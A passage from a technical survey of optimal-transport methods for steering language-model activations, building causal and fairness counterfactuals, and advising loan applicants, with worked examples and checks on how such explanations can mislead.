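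The simplest map adds the difference between the two means to every state. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, prove that no affine map can match the means with a smaller average squared change. No nonaffine map can either, because the average squared change is always at least the squared distance between the means.

Singh and colleagues also match the covariances, which gives the Gaussian transport map from the section on parametric maps. They call this version MiMiC. After the map is applied, the average squared distance between the representations of two texts is the same whether the texts come from different groups or the same group. A non-linear classifier may still tell the groups apart, because only the means and covariances match.

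Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, treat each coordinate of the hidden state separately. They sort its source and target values, pair them by rank and fit a straight line $\omega a+\beta$ to the pairs. With $\tilde a_i$ and $\tilde b_i$ for the sorted values minus their means, the least-squares slope is

$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i\tilde a_i\tilde b_i}{\sum_i\tilde a_i^2}.$$

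The paper's formula wrongly has $\tilde b_i^2$ in the denominator. For source values of 1, 2 and 3 and target values of 5, 7 and 9, it gives a slope of 0.5, but the correct slope is 2, which reproduces the target.

This map needs only two numbers per coordinate, but, like the feature-by-feature quantile plots, it ignores how coordinates vary together. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order, rerunning the model each time so that later maps account for the earlier ones. Setting the strength between 0 and 1 moves each value part of the way to its mapped value.

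### What the spread adds to the mean

Both papers compare their full map with a plain shift of the mean. The table's first four rows come from Singh and colleagues, who match all covariances, and the last four from Rodríguez and colleagues, who rescale each coordinate.

| Measure | No move | Mean only | Mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| Gender gap, GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
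| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Toxic continuations, GPT-2 large | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| Toxic continuations, Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Truthful answers, Gemma 2 2B | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Truthful answers, Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Singh and colleagues measured the gender gap on short biographies. They moved the states of men's biographies to match those of women's, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap is the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicts their profession correctly. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Because they trained the classifier after the move, these figures show how much usable information about gender remained in the states, but not how an existing classifier uses gender.

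Matching covariances clearly helped in the first four rows, but rescaling coordinates made little difference in the last four. Correlations between coordinates may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different models, and for toxicity Singh and colleagues moved only the last layer's states. Singh and colleagues also ran a test on two dialects of English, where matching only the means reduced bias about as much as matching both the means and the covariances.

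Rescaling mattered more when the aim was to make Gemma write about a chosen concept. With the rescaled map, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, the full transport, where the median rate was 87% of sentences. The plain shift worked best at about 2.5, so a shift equal to the difference in means was too small. The same coordinate-wise maps also work on image generators. In Stable Diffusion XL, they raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

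### Joint training and clusters

Fitting one layer at a time ignores what each map does to later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, a method that trains the maps for all layers together. Its loss adds up the one-dimensional Wasserstein distances for every coordinate and layer. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxic continuations by Gemma 2 2B from 4.0% to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for the layer-by-layer maps. On DeepSeek-7B, the two methods performed about equally well. LinEAS maps are also easier to combine. Applying the maps for two concepts in turn produced both concepts in 19% of texts, compared with 1.3% for the layer-by-layer maps and 17% for asking the model for both concepts in the prompt.

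A map for toxic text can also alter harmless text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) extends LinEAS with a learned steering strength for each state. Training with the Wasserstein loss alone pushed all the strengths close to 1, so the method also penalises changes to states that should stay unchanged.

In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept may occupy several regions of the hidden space. Their method, CHaRS, divides the source and target states into clusters and computes an entropic transport plan between the clusters. It then moves each state by a mixture of the cluster displacements, giving more weight to nearby clusters.

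Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, shows that the plan may contribute little. Under any plan, the average displacement, weighted by cluster size, equals the difference in means. In the earlier example with sources at 0 and 1 and destinations at 2 and 4, the displacements are 2 and 3 under the sorted plan, 4 and 1 under the crossed plan, and 3 and 2 under an even split, so the average is always 2.5. A clustered map can therefore differ from a plain shift only for states whose weights depart from the cluster sizes. With the settings used by Abdullaev and colleagues, the weights stay close to those sizes. In all eight of Makarov's comparisons, CHaRS matched a plain shift to within 10% on toxicity or 2% on fluency.

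Makarov then built a version with 32 clusters and weights that were much more local. At a high strength, it left 37–39% less toxicity than the plain shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on a second model, Granite. But a nearly constant map built from the same clusters also left 14–30% less toxicity than the plain shift, so part of the gain may come from a better overall direction. Makarov did not test whether another way of pairing clusters would work as well as transport.

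### What a moved state explains

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) sets a clear standard for testing whether a language model uses a grammatical feature. Researchers change only the part of the model's internal state that encodes the feature. If the predicted words then change as the grammar requires, the model uses that feature.

Transport between two sets of texts supports a weaker conclusion. If moving the states makes the output less toxic, later layers respond to some difference between the two sets. But toxic and non-toxic comments may also differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and the map changes all of these together. Success also doesn't show that the chosen direction is the only one that matters, because Makarov notes that different steering vectors can have almost the same effect.

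A moved state may also correspond to no text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states, and gives an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from its states. SipIt tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the state there, then moves to the next position. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a difference of means to a state almost surely moves it to a point that none of these prompts produces.

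Mishra and colleagues tested this on three small chat models, using one shift that affects refusals and another that affects the model's persona. SipIt recovered the prompts from the original states but failed at the first token for every prompt whose states had been shifted. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got back the original prompt rather than a counterfactual one, and the model answered it as it would have without the shift.

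The theorem concerns exact matches, so it applies to tiny, harmless shifts as well as large ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some other text comes close enough to have the same effect.

### Turning moved states back into text

*Intervention Lens* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) represents a whole biography by a single averaged state and uses MiMiC to move that state from the male to the female distribution, or the reverse. A second model then generates a text, computes its state, compares it with the moved state and revises the text, over 20 rounds. The method accepts a text whose state only approximately matches the moved state.

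Readers usually saw the intended change. They identified the subject as a woman in 86% of the texts made from men's biographies, compared with 10% of the originals. They identified the subject as a man in 82% of the texts made from women's biographies, compared with 3% of the originals.

Changing the subject's gender also changed other details in the texts. Doctors' biographies often lost "Dr." and gained "Ms." when the subject became a woman, and "developer" became more common when the subject became a man. In one example, a Florida lawyer whose biography mentioned "a variety of different issues" became a woman whose fields included family law. These changes show that the representations mix gender with occupation and status, which would not have been visible in a list of coordinates.

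The inversion itself causes some of the changes. Even without a move, it alters numbers and places and makes the text much more predictable. GPT-2's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 105 for the originals to 53 for unmoved reconstructions, and was 52 after the move. Avitan and colleagues therefore count a word as changed only if it differs from the unmoved reconstruction, but they acknowledge that this does not fully separate the effects of the inversion from those of the move.

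*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) avoids inversion by altering the model and regenerating a text with the same random draws that produced the original. Differences between the two texts come from the alteration rather than from chance. Here too, the alterations had side effects, as those aimed at gender changed unrelated completions.

A reconstructed text has an advantage over a moved state because an analyst can give it to the unmodified model. If the output changes as desired and the text is close to the original, it is a counterfactual explanation in the ordinary sense. Avitan and colleagues asked readers about the subject's gender. The answers show that the edit worked, but not that it would change an existing classifier's decision.

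## Whether a transported input is what would have happened

The word "counterfactual" covers two questions. One is which changes to an input would change the model's output, and anyone who can run the model can check the answer. The other is what a person's features would have been if something in the world had been different, such as their sex or the school they went to. Answering it depends on knowing what causes those features, which a classifier does not model.

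A transport plan alone answers neither question, because it only pairs two populations at the lowest total cost. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) apply an optimal map to the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women. The map sends a man of 190 cm and 80 kg to a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg. She is more typical than the woman of 190 cm and 80 kg we would get by changing only the man's recorded sex. But the calculation uses no information about how sex affects growth, so the claim that he would have been 177 cm tall as a woman needs further assumptions.

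### A causal model as a family of couplings

A structural causal model computes each variable from its direct causes and an unobserved background variable. Let $S$ be a person's group, $X$ their features and $U$ the background variables behind those features. If the causal graph has no cycles, we can substitute the equations into one another until $X=f_S(U)$. To find out what someone in group $s$ would have been like in group $s'$, one infers $U$ from their features, changes the group to $s'$ and recomputes the features with the same $U$. Doing this for everyone in group $s$ gives the joint distribution

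$$\pi^*_{s\to s'}=\text{law of }\bigl(f_s(U),\,f_{s'}(U)\bigr)\ \text{given } S=s .$$

This is a coupling between actual and counterfactual features. De Lara and colleagues therefore define a transport-based counterfactual model as a family of couplings, one for each ordered pair of groups. Each coupling must have the two observed populations as its marginals, a group's coupling with itself must pair each individual with itself, and the coupling from $s'$ to $s$ must be the reverse of the one from $s$ to $s'$.

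Many families meet these conditions. For example, one could match every man equally to all women, but then his own height would have no effect on the match. De Lara and colleagues prefer optimal transport because it pairs similar people and, when there is only one feature, matches them by rank.

One causal model of the law-school data assumes that race shifts the exam score and the grade average by constant amounts. Its pairs of students and counterparts are fairly similar to those from the optimal map. However, the causal model gives some students grade averages above the maximum of 4.0, and the optimal map, estimated from 800 students per group, pairs outliers poorly.

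### When the cheapest pairing is the causal one

De Lara and colleagues prove that the optimal map for squared distance equals the causal map under these conditions:

1. The causal graph has no cycles.
2. No feature influences group membership, and the background variables behind the group are independent of those behind the features.
3. Each $f_s$ is injective, so a person's group and features determine $U$.
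4. Each group has a density and finite second moments.
5. The causal map $f_{s'}\circ f_s^{-1}$ is the gradient of a convex function.

The proof starts from the third condition, which makes the causal coupling a map. The second condition gives $U$ the same distribution in every group, so this map carries the observed group $s$ exactly onto the observed group $s'$. Only one gradient of a convex function can do that, and it is the optimal map.

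Linear additive models meet the last condition. If $X=MX+wS+b+U$, where the matrix $M$ contains the effects of features on one another, the causal map is

$$x\ \mapsto\ x+(I-M)^{-1}w\,(s'-s).$$

Suppose that moving from group 0 to group 1 directly adds 2 to income and 1 to savings, and that each unit of income adds half a unit of savings. Everyone then gains 2 in both income and savings. An analyst who knew the model had this form could estimate the shift from the difference in means, without computing a transport plan. The theorem also covers some non-linear models, such as those whose causal map scales all features by the same factor and then shifts them.

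A simple interaction is enough to break the last condition. Let the two features be independent standard normals in group 0. Belonging to group 1 leaves the first feature alone and adds its value to the second, so the causal map sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1,\,x_1+x_2)$. The Gaussian formula gives the optimal map

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.89&0.45\\0.45&1.34\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a person at (1, 0), the causal answer is (1, 1) and the optimal map gives (0.89, 0.45). The group has no effect on the first feature, but the optimal map changes it because changing both features lowers the mean squared distance across the population from 1 to 0.53.

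The second condition fails when people choose their group. Suppose a training course adds 1 to everyone's $X$, but only people with $U>0$ take it. The trained and untrained groups then differ by 2.6 on average, so any transport map between them gives an average change of 2.6, of which the course causes only 1.

Refused and accepted applicants always violate this condition, because their features determine the decision. If the bank had accepted an applicant with an income of 3, their income would still have been 3, at least on the day of the decision, even if the plan sends it to 9.

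If the third condition fails, one person can have several counterfactuals. For instance, if income is recorded in bands, many values of $U$ fit the same record, and the causal coupling then divides a person's probability among several counterfactuals, as a transport plan can.

### Identical populations, different answers

The last condition can fail with a single feature, and then no amount of data on features and groups can reveal the failure. Let $U$ be standard normal, with $X=U$ in group 0 and $X=3-U$ in group 1. The two populations are $N(0,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, so the optimal map is $x+3$, but the causal map is $3-x$. Transport moves a person at $x=1$ to 4, whereas the causal model gives 2.

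The first four conditions hold. The causal map does not satisfy the fifth because it is decreasing, and the derivative of a convex function never decreases. A second model, with $X=3+U$ in group 1, produces the same two populations, and in that model the optimal map correctly gives what would have happened.

A randomised experiment would not distinguish the two models either, because assigning people to group 1 at random produces $N(3,1)$ under both. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) makes the general point that one can change a model's counterfactual part without changing its assumptions about interventions. The experiment does identify the average effect of 3, but everyone gains 3 under $x+3$, whereas the 7% of people who start above 1.5 lose under $3-x$. A reversal like $3-x$ is plausible where two treatments suit opposite kinds of people, as two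 teaching methods might.

With one feature, assuming that every $f_s$ is increasing rules out the reversal. With several features, assuming only that each $f_s$ is invertible does not determine the counterfactual, because rotating Gaussian background noise leaves its distribution unchanged but changes who corresponds to whom. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) instead assumes that each $f_s$ is the optimal map from a fixed noise distribution to the observed group. This makes each $f_s$, and therefore the counterfactual, unique.

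They also claim that the resulting map between groups never turns the displacement between two people by more than a right angle. That is false in general, because composing two optimal maps need not give an optimal or even a monotone one. For example, let

$$f_0(u)=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}u,\qquad f_1(u)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}u .$$

Both maps are gradients of convex functions. Two people whose noise differs by (3, 2) differ by (4, −1) in group 0 and by (3, 20) in group 1, and the dot product of these last two differences is −8. The counterfactual also depends on the assumed noise distribution. If the noise has the same distribution as group 0, $f_0$ leaves everyone in place and the result is the direct optimal map, but other distributions can give different counterfactuals.

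De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues test the approach on ellipses, where the true answers are known. The hidden variables are the two half-axes, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is the position of a point on the ellipse. Their transport-based network has an average error of 0.76%, against 2.30% for a similar network without transport. But the true equations violate the monotonicity assumption, because on an ellipse centred at the origin, a longer half-axis moves the point to the right at 0 degrees and to the left at 180. Something other than monotonicity must therefore partly explain the low error, perhaps the smooth variation of the network's output with the angle.

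### Training a predictor on matched pairs

Counterfactual fairness requires a predictor $h$ to treat each person and their counterfactual in the other group alike, so that $h(x,s)=h(x',s')$ for every pair in the causal coupling. FlipTest used transport pairs to audit a finished model. De Lara and colleagues use them in training, by minimising

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{average of }\bigl(h(x,s)-h(x',s')\bigr)^2\text{ over the matched pairs}.$$

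They tried this with logistic and linear regression on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the law-school data and a set of crime rates in US communities. They averaged each result over ten random splits into training and test data. For the classifiers, they counted a person as fairly treated if at least 90% of the mass matched to that person received the same decision. Raising $\lambda$ increased the share of people treated fairly but reduced accuracy. An existing method that aims only at equal prediction rates between groups lost less accuracy for the same level of group equality, but did less to make predictions similar within matched pairs.

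On the law-school data, De Lara and colleagues also measured unfairness over the pairs from the linear causal model. The causal and transport-based measures fell almost together. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't confirm that the linear model describes how race affects grades.

When transport pairs are not causal counterparts, equal scores within each pair don't guarantee equal scores for causal counterparts. In the sign-flip example, the predictor $h(x,0)=x$ and $h(x,1)=x-3$ gives both members of every transport pair the same score. But the causal counterpart of the person at 1 is at 2, and the predictor gives them scores of 1 and −1.

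A predictor that is counterfactually fair under at least one coupling of the two populations must produce the same distribution of predictions in both groups. De Lara and colleagues prove a partial converse. If a classifier accepts the same share of both groups, some coupling makes it counterfactually fair. That coupling pairs accepted people with accepted people and refused people with refused people, and it exists however arbitrary the decisions are. They regard this as an ethical risk and conclude that practitioners must be able to justify their coupling.

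### Transport along a causal graph

Causal knowledge can replace some of these assumptions. In *Optimal Transport for Counterfactual Estimation*, Charpentier, Flachaire and Gallic (2023) study how a mother's smoking or race affects the probability of an unnatural birth. A treatment may change features one would normally hold fixed. If smoking lowers birth weight, for example, comparing babies of equal weight removes part of its effect. The paper instead compares a baby with the one at the same quantile of weight in the other group, and uses optimal transport when there are several such features.

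Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, move one feature at a time, in the order of a known causal graph. Let $F_{s,j}$ be the distribution function of feature $j$ in group $s$, given its parents (the features that directly cause it). The new value is

$$x_j'=F_{1,j}^{-1}\Bigl(F_{0,j}\bigl(x_j\mid x_{\text{parents}}\bigr)\,\Big|\,x'_{\text{parents}}\Bigr).$$

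So a person keeps their rank among people with the same parent values, and the second step uses the parents' new values. If every feature has all earlier features as parents, this is the Knothe–Rosenblatt map.

In the interaction example, the first feature influences the second. The person at (1, 0) keeps a first value of 1, because that feature has the same distribution in both groups. Their second value, 0, is the median in their own group for people with a first value of 1, so it moves to the corresponding median in group 1, which is 1. The result is (1, 1), the causal answer that the optimal map did not give. If we assume instead that the second feature influences the first, the same procedure gives (0.71, 0).

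Fernandes Machado and colleagues show how much this can matter to an explanation. In their simulated example, a person in group 0 has a score of 18.2%. The counterfactual score is 61.4% if the first feature causes the second, and 56.3% if the second causes the first. In the former case, the change divides into −10.7 percentage points for the group label, +15.6 for the first feature and +38.2 for the second. (The printed scoring formula would make the first figure +19.5, so it seems to have a sign error.)

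The comparison on real data covers sequential transport, multivariate optimal transport, and Fairadapt, which uses quantile regression along the same graph as sequential transport. The table gives the average change in predicted probability when the protected group takes on its counterfactual features and the other group's label.

| Data and prediction | Label only | Optimal transport | Fairadapt | Sequential transport |
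|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, Black to White: high grades | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Adult, women to men: high income | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS, non-White to White: reoffending | 0.02 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The methods agree on the law-school data, which have only two features to move, but on COMPAS they disagree even about the sign. Fairadapt and sequential transport use the same graph, so the gap between them must come from estimation, including how they treat categories. Sequential transport predicts category probabilities from the moved parents and draws a category at random from them, which discards any information that the original category gave about the person. Features with many parents are also difficult, because few people share any given combination of parent values.

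Fernandes Machado and colleagues test a wrong graph by adding an arrow between two independent features, and find that the counterfactuals hardly change. This error is mild because conditioning on an irrelevant feature adds noise to the estimates but leaves the true map unchanged. In their other example, by contrast, reversing a real arrow moved the score by five points.

Sequential transport does not solve the sign-flip problem, even with the right graph. With one feature, it is the same as rank matching, so it sends 1 to 4. The method assumes that each equation increases with its background variable, and a graph does not show whether this is true.

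### Moving the hidden causes

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the graph, the equations and the distribution of the background variables are all known. They also ask about backtracking counterfactuals rather than interventions. For example, suppose a common signal has stopped two production lines in a factory, and we want to know whether line B would have kept running if line A had. An intervention overrides line A's controls and leaves the signal on, so line B stays stopped. A backtracking counterfactual leaves the controls unchanged, so line A could have been running only if the signal had been off, in which case line B would have been running too.

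Several hidden states may fit the observed features, so the method starts from a distribution over those states. Liu and colleagues use the name OT-CF for the nearest-point solution described earlier and IOT-CF for the version that also keeps the background variables independent.

One of their examples has three equations:

$$X_1=U_1,\qquad X_2=X_1^2+X_1U_2+U_2^2,\qquad X_3=X_1X_2+U_3 .$$

The observed values are $X_1=0$, $X_2=1$ and $X_3=1$, so $U_1=0$, $U_3=1$, and $U_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. What would $X_3$ have been if $X_2$ had been 2?

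| | New $(U_1,U_2)$ | Squared distance | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OT-CF | (0.19, 1.31) or (−0.19, −1.31) | 0.13 | 1.37 or 0.63 |
| IOT-CF | (0, 1.41) or (0, −1.41) | 0.17 | 1 |

OT-CF requires the two hidden causes to have matching signs. If they were independent, the combination (0.19, −1.31) would also occur and give $X_2=1.5$ instead of 2. IOT-CF therefore keeps $U_1$ at 0. Liu and colleagues suggest that ignoring independence may give implausible outcomes, but they acknowledge that dependence does not make a backtracking answer invalid. Learning the value of a common effect normally makes its independent causes dependent.

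OT-CF was also compared with interventions in three larger synthetic models. In the five-variable model, the original equations could have produced all the interventional outcomes, and OT-CF had a 43% lower transport cost than the interventions, which is the quantity it minimises. In the six-variable model, 88% of the interventional outcomes were possible under the original equations, and in the ten-variable model none were. Interventions replace an equation on purpose, so producing impossible outcomes is not a fault, but an intervention that does so cannot explain how the system could have reached that state by itself.

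Earlier backtracking methods require the analyst to choose a probability distribution for moving from one hidden state to another. In the three-equation example, changing the scale of that distribution changed the average transport distance from 2.57 to 0.15. Optimal transport requires the analyst to choose a ground cost instead. That choice is just as much a judgement, and the cost depends on the arbitrary units of the hidden variables.

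Liu and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic models. The number of hidden states can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and their polynomial model has 192 hidden states with only six variables.

### Advice when one change causes another

Recourse depends on what will happen if the applicant acts, so it calls for an intervention. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 8, and an applicant has 3 of each. The nearest approved point is (4, 4). If each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings, raising income by 1 brings savings to 3.5, so the applicant has to save only another 0.5 to reach that point.

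Higher income can also reduce savings. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city, savings might fall by half a unit for each extra unit of income. An applicant who follows the advice to raise income by 2 then ends up at (5, 2), and the bank refuses them again. They would need to raise income by 4 to get the loan.

The remedy is to price the actions instead of the differences between the two records. In a linear additive model, the actions that move someone from $x$ to $y$ are $(I-M)(y-x)$, so a suitable ground cost is

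$$c(x,y)=\lVert(I-M)(y-x)\rVert^2 .$$

Moving from (3, 3) to (4, 4) has a cost of 1.25 when income adds to savings and 3.25 when it reduces them, whereas the ordinary squared distance is 2 in both cases. The new cost is squared distance in the variables $(I-M)x$, so an analyst can transform the features and use the same transport algorithms. In this model, the new cost also equals the squared distance between hidden causes, which Liu and colleagues minimise.

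Assigning costs to actions also changes how to treat features that people cannot set directly. For example, people cannot choose their credit score, but paying off debt may raise it. An infinite cost on any change in the score would rule this out. The infinite cost should apply only to setting the score directly, so that the score can still change as a result of other actions.

All this requires an estimate of $M$, and even a good randomised trial may not be enough to advise one person. Suppose a training course changes standardised incomes by one of the two rules in the sign-flip example, $x+3$ or $3-x$, and the bank requires an income of 3. Under either rule, a trial would show that half the people who take the course qualify. These are the people who started at 0 or above if the rule is $x+3$, and at 0 or below if it is $3-x$. The bank can therefore tell applicants what share of them will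 qualify, but it cannot promise the applicant at 1 that the course will be enough.

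## How the explanation can misrepresent the model, and how to check

A method can solve its transport problem exactly and still misrepresent the model. Such errors often leave the reported transport cost and distances unchanged, so finding them requires extra runs of the model or the solver.

### Two models, one plan

A transport plan from refused to accepted applicants uses the model only to sort applicants into those two groups. Suppose the refused applicants have income and savings of (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the accepted ones have (4, 4) and (5, 5). One bank approves anyone with an income of at least 3 and ignores savings, while another approves anyone with savings of at least 3 and ignores income. Both banks produce the same groups and therefore the same plan, which raises both features by 3 for every refused applicant.

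The explanation can misrepresent the model when features are correlated. If income and savings rise together in the data, the plan changes both, even if the model uses only one. To find out which one the model uses, an analyst can start from a destination and return one feature at a time to its original value. For the applicant who moves from (1, 1) to (4, 4), the bank that looks only at income approves (4, 1) and refuses (1, 4), and the bank that looks only at savings does the opposite. A bank that accepts either a high income or high savings approves both inputs, so a feature can matter even if returning it alone changes nothing. COLA's Shapley values account for this possibility.

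Retraining the model without one of the correlated features is a more informative test than replacing its weights with random numbers. A random model labels people differently, so the plan will usually change, but that shows only that the plan depends on the labels. If the retrained model gives everyone in the sample the same label as before, the plan stays the same, even though the model cannot be using the missing feature.

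The method in the 2024 preprint by Ehyaei and colleagues uses slightly more information from the model, because the model's score determines which accepted people fall in the target band. Two models that assign identical labels can rank the accepted people differently and so produce different bands. Once the band is fixed, the transport plan doesn't depend on the model any further.

### People whose scores fall

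Output matching compares the distribution of the model's scores with a target distribution and ignores which person gets which score. Suppose three people score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and the target scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. A search that changes their scores to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, matches the target exactly and raises the average from 0.5 to 0.67. But the third person's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so if loan approval requires 0.7, that person no longer qualifies.

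With a linear score, the lowest-cost solution would keep the three people in order. Discount and DISCOVER, however, accept any list that passes two tests on whole populations rather than individuals. Scores can also fall without any change of order if the target scores at the top ranks are lower than the current ones.

The analyst can check for this by subtracting each person's old score from their new one and reporting how many scores fall and by how much. Comparing the mean squared change in score per person with the squared Wasserstein distance between the old and new scores shows how much people have been reordered. The two figures are equal when everyone keeps their rank, but in the example they are 0.163 and 0.03. If too many people's scores fall, the analyst can add the constraint $f(x_i')\ge f(x_i)$ for every person and accept a higher transport cost.

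For COMPAS, Gu and colleagues plot the input distances person by person but combine the outputs into one cumulative curve, which cannot show a swap. Their plot of the cardiovascular data is more useful here because it has an arrow for each patient from the old readings to the new ones, coloured by the reduction in predicted risk.

### Many populations with the same outputs

By varying $U_x$, Cao and colleagues found four populations of blood-pressure readings that differed from one another but had almost the same predicted risks. The model was a radial basis function network, and only systolic and diastolic pressure could change. The inputs may therefore be hard to infer from the outputs. They present this diversity as useful, and it is for someone choosing between courses of action. But a reader who sees only one of the four populations could mistake its readings for something the model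 requires.

This happens because the model gives many inputs the same score. In the earlier loan example, the bank requires income and savings to add up to at least 8, and the applicant has 3 of each. If the squared change may be at most 4, acceptable recommendations include earning 2 more, saving 2 more, and any mixture of the two that adds up to 2.

The four populations came from different thresholds, so they don't show how many solutions a single threshold allows. To find out, the analyst can fix the thresholds and rerun the search from other starting points. The analyst then needs to compare the populations feature by feature, because two runs can reach the same objective value with different inputs. Gu and colleagues ran DISCOVER with five random seeds and found that its Monte Carlo version varied more between runs than its genetic version, but their plots show only the distances and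 the objective.

Restarts may keep leading to the same solution even when others exist. A more thorough test keeps the same constraints and searches for the smallest and largest average change in each feature. In the loan example, each feature's average increase can be anywhere from 0 to 2. The explanation should give these ranges and call a change necessary only if its range excludes zero.

### Recommendations that fail on a similar model

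Several models can also fit the same data about equally well but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and call the set of near-optimal models the Rashomon set. A counterfactual just inside one model's approved region may therefore fail when the bank retrains its model.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the Rashomon set of a linear model by an ellipsoid around the trained weights $\hat\theta$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the extra training loss they tolerate, and let the matrix $H$ describe how steeply the loss rises as the weights change. An input $x$ reaches the threshold $t$ under every model in the ellipsoid exactly when

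$$\hat\theta\cdot x-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x^\top H^{-1}x}\ \ge\ t .$$

In the loan example, both weights are 1 and $t=8$. If $H=\operatorname{diag}(100,25)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the lowest score at (4, 4) is 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, so some nearly equivalent model would refuse the applicant. With equal amounts of income and savings, the applicant needs about 4.21 of each to be approved by all the nearly equivalent models. The ellipsoid is exact for linear models with squared-error loss and approximate for logistic regression. For neural networks, it covers only changes in the last layer.

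Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measures how much harder it is to find a change that satisfies many models than one that satisfies a single model. The test on German Credit data used 24 linear models and let each applicant move at most 2 standardised units. For a single model, a successful change existed in 92.5% of cases on average. Only 64.4% of applicants had a successful change for every model when the change could differ between models, and 57.2% had one change that worked for all 24. When the limit was raised to 5 units, Jabbari's method found a common change for 99.7% of applicants.

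A change that works on known models may fail on new ones. On the Give Me Some Credit data, Jabbari's method found a change for every applicant that satisfied all 24 known linear models, but none of these changes satisfied all 50 new models. The method of Turbal and colleagues satisfied all 50 for 99% of applicants, although the new models came from the ellipsoid it was designed to cover. On German Credit, 94% of applicants had a change within the limit that satisfied 12 known neural networks, but the shortest such change did not satisfy all 50 new networks for any applicant.

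Both papers concern recourse for one person at a time, but the check works for any transported population. The analyst retrains the model several times, keeps the versions with similar accuracy, and tests the finished counterfactuals on each one. At least some of these models must not have been used to find the counterfactuals. Solutions to the label problem are especially likely to fail because they put people on the decision boundary. Plans whose endpoints are real accepted people may do better if those people have high scores. Turbal and colleagues offer a version of their method that searches only among training inputs.

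### Plans that depend on one person's data

An exact plan can change completely when one input changes slightly. Suppose we write each applicant's income and savings as a pair, in tens of thousands of pounds. Refused applicant A is at (1, 1), and the accepted applicants are at (5, 3) and (3, 5). A second refused applicant, B, has savings of 2 and an income of either 1.9 or 2.1.

| B's income | A goes to | B goes to | Total cost |
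|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | (5, 3) | (3, 5) | 30.21 |
| 2.1 | (3, 5) | (5, 3) | 29.41 |

If B earns £2,000 more, A's recommendation changes from earning 4 more and saving 2 more to earning 2 more and saving 4 more. If B's income then stays at 2.1 but the weight on income is reduced by 10%, the plan reverses again. The total transport cost hardly changes, so a stable Wasserstein distance isn't evidence of a stable plan. Black and colleagues had this problem with the exact map in FlipTest.

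To measure the instability, an analyst can bootstrap the plan by redrawing both lists with replacement and solving again, perhaps 200 times. Each redraw has about a 37% chance of omitting any given person, so the people whose advice is being studied should stay on the list while the others vary. In a separate set of runs, the analyst should keep the data fixed and multiply each feature's weight by a random factor between one half and two. For each person, the analyst can report how far the destination moves and whether the suggested change in any feature reverses direction.

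Entropic regularisation makes the plan less sensitive. With $\varepsilon=2$, A's probability of going to (5, 3) is 0.525 when B earns 1.9 and 0.475 when B earns 2.1. These near-even probabilities correctly reflect how little reason the data give to prefer either destination. A larger $\varepsilon$ would also even out the probabilities when the data clearly support one destination, so the bootstrap is still needed. If individual destinations are unstable but the average change in each feature is stable, the explanation should give only the averages.

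### Combinations that nobody has

A moved input can have a plausible value for every feature and still be implausible as a whole, like a 22-year-old with 20 years of work experience.

The sliced distance takes combinations of features into account, but its average can hide large moves. Suppose a sample has 100 people and 20 standardised features. Moving one person by three standard deviations adds at most 9/(100 · 20) = 0.0045 to the squared distance, averaged over all directions. The default input threshold of 0.4 in COLA's package would therefore allow 88 people to move that far, ignoring the allowance for sampling error. The threshold also doesn't prevent them from landing where there are no data.

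A simple way to test whether the moved inputs are plausible is to compute the distance from each one to its nearest real input in the sample. The analyst computes the same distance for real inputs held out of the sample, and flags any moved input whose distance is greater than 95% of theirs. About 5% of plausible inputs will also be flagged, so a much larger share suggests that some of the moved inputs are implausible. With only a few features, the analyst can use an estimate of the population's density instead.

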